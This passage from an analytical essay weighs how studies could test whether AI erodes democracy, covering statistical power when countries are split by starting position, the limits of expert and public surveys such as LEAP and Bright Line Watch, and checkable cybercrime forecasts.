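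| How well starting position predicts the effect | Exposed countries that fall, out of 28 | Exposed countries that rise, out of 28 | Average effect | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost perfectly | 25 | 0 | −0.09 | 98% |
| Fairly well | 18 | 1 | −0.06 | 72% |
| Not at all | About 8 | About 3 | −0.02 | 13% |

If the model is right and researchers can measure starting positions, the split makes success likely instead of unlikely. Otherwise, it lowers the chance of success from 30% to 13%, because the group is a third of the size and its average effect is no larger.

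Testing several groups also raises the risk of a false alarm. With three groups, the chance that at least one shows an effect that does not exist is 14% instead of 5%. Researchers can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence in each group, but this lowers the chance of success in the middle row from 72% to 56%. They should also choose the groups before seeing the results, since almost any set of countries can be divided in a way that makes a pattern appear.

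The study would be less likely to detect improvements than declines. If all the countries that AI helped were in the group with weak states, about 8 of the 28 exposed countries in that group would rise by 0.10. The average gain across the 28 would be 0.03, which the study would detect only about one time in four. Researchers could correctly report that AI made strong states despotic and miss the countries that it had brought into the corridor.

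Classifying countries by starting position is a weak point, because a country like Belarus would be in the strong-state group on one index and the weak-state group on another. The most practical approach is probably to use each country's average over several years before 2020 on more than one measure, and to exclude countries whose group depends on the measure, though this shrinks the sample.

### Forecasts and surveys

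Such tests will take years to produce results, so some researchers have surveyed experts about what they expect. The most useful surveys ask for predictions that can later be checked.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, the institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. There are currently two, China and Russia, and the typical expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the typical expert gave a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

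The question resolves by the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, which makes it checkable but insensitive. The index has two categories of democracy, followed by "hybrid regime" and "authoritarian". If India or the United States fell from a democracy to a hybrid regime, most people would consider it a disaster, but the count of authoritarian countries would stay at two.

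The choice of index also matters, because a forecaster could correctly predict conditions in the world and still be wrong about the EIU's index. For 2025, V-Dem and Freedom House both found more countries declining than improving. But the EIU's world average rose by 0.02 on a ten-point scale, one of the largest increases since 2012, and its count of democracies rose from 77 to 80, according to Democracy Without Borders.

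The condition "if AI progress is rapid" has its own resolution problem, because the panel's scenarios for 2030 are descriptions and its members will later choose the one that best matches events. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute changed the wording of its report after critics pointed out that this figure is a prediction about colleagues' opinions, not the probability of rapid progress. A difference between the rapid and slow scenarios would also not necessarily be an effect of AI, since a world with very fast AI progress may also have more international tension or looser laws.

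Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a much larger number in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The average for "power centralization" was 18%, with a margin from 12% to 25%. It was still above 10% with practical precautions.

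The 18% estimate covers more than the chance of dictatorship. The study describes the risk as the concentration of both power and resources, including inequality. Its definition of catastrophe covers "authoritarian lock-in" but also a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the experts may have had different events in mind, such as a coup or a financial crash. Saeri and colleagues point out that the numbers are summaries of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. It will not be possible to tell in 2030 whether the experts were right.

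Surveys of other groups are even less like a test. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050 and 53% expected threats to American democracy. A Swedish questionnaire in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked people whether and when AI would cause a "very large deterioration of democracy", without defining one. The answers are evidence of public anxiety, which may affect how people vote, but they cannot turn out to be right or wrong.

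Experts also tend to be too gloomy about politics. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, checked political scientists' past forecasts in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*. Even the most accurate group, specialists in American politics, overestimated the probability of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Their forecasts had an average squared error of just under 0.2, where answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. LEAP's experts are different people answering questions about a more distant future, so the same bias may not apply, but the finding is a reason to suspect that their 25% is too high.

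In Bright Line Watch's July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists, *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the experts saw a partial recovery in American democracy from the low points of President Trump's second term. If they are right, a study that began at one of those low points could credit AI with a recovery that had other causes.

The index that Astral Codex Ten describes is a good model for an early-warning system. Bright Line Watch chose 153 specific questions about American democracy, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election, and people forecast the answers on the website Metaculus. The index rises as the bad outcomes become more likely. Its expected level for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and fell to 39% within months, whereas V-Dem publishes its scores once a year. The questions are not about AI and cover only one country. Forecasters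 could answer similar questions for each of several dozen countries, such as whether, by a certain date, police will be able to search live camera footage for a named person without a judge's approval.

LEAP's cybercrime forecasts will be among the first that can be checked. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, up about 26% from 2024, in line with growth over the previous few years. The typical expert predicted losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and $46 billion and $70 billion in 2031. Growth at the recent pace would put 2026 losses at $26–27 billion. A result near $31 billion would be the first sign in these figures that growth had sped up, though it would take police records of solved cases to tell whether the state was losing control or criminals were just stealing more.
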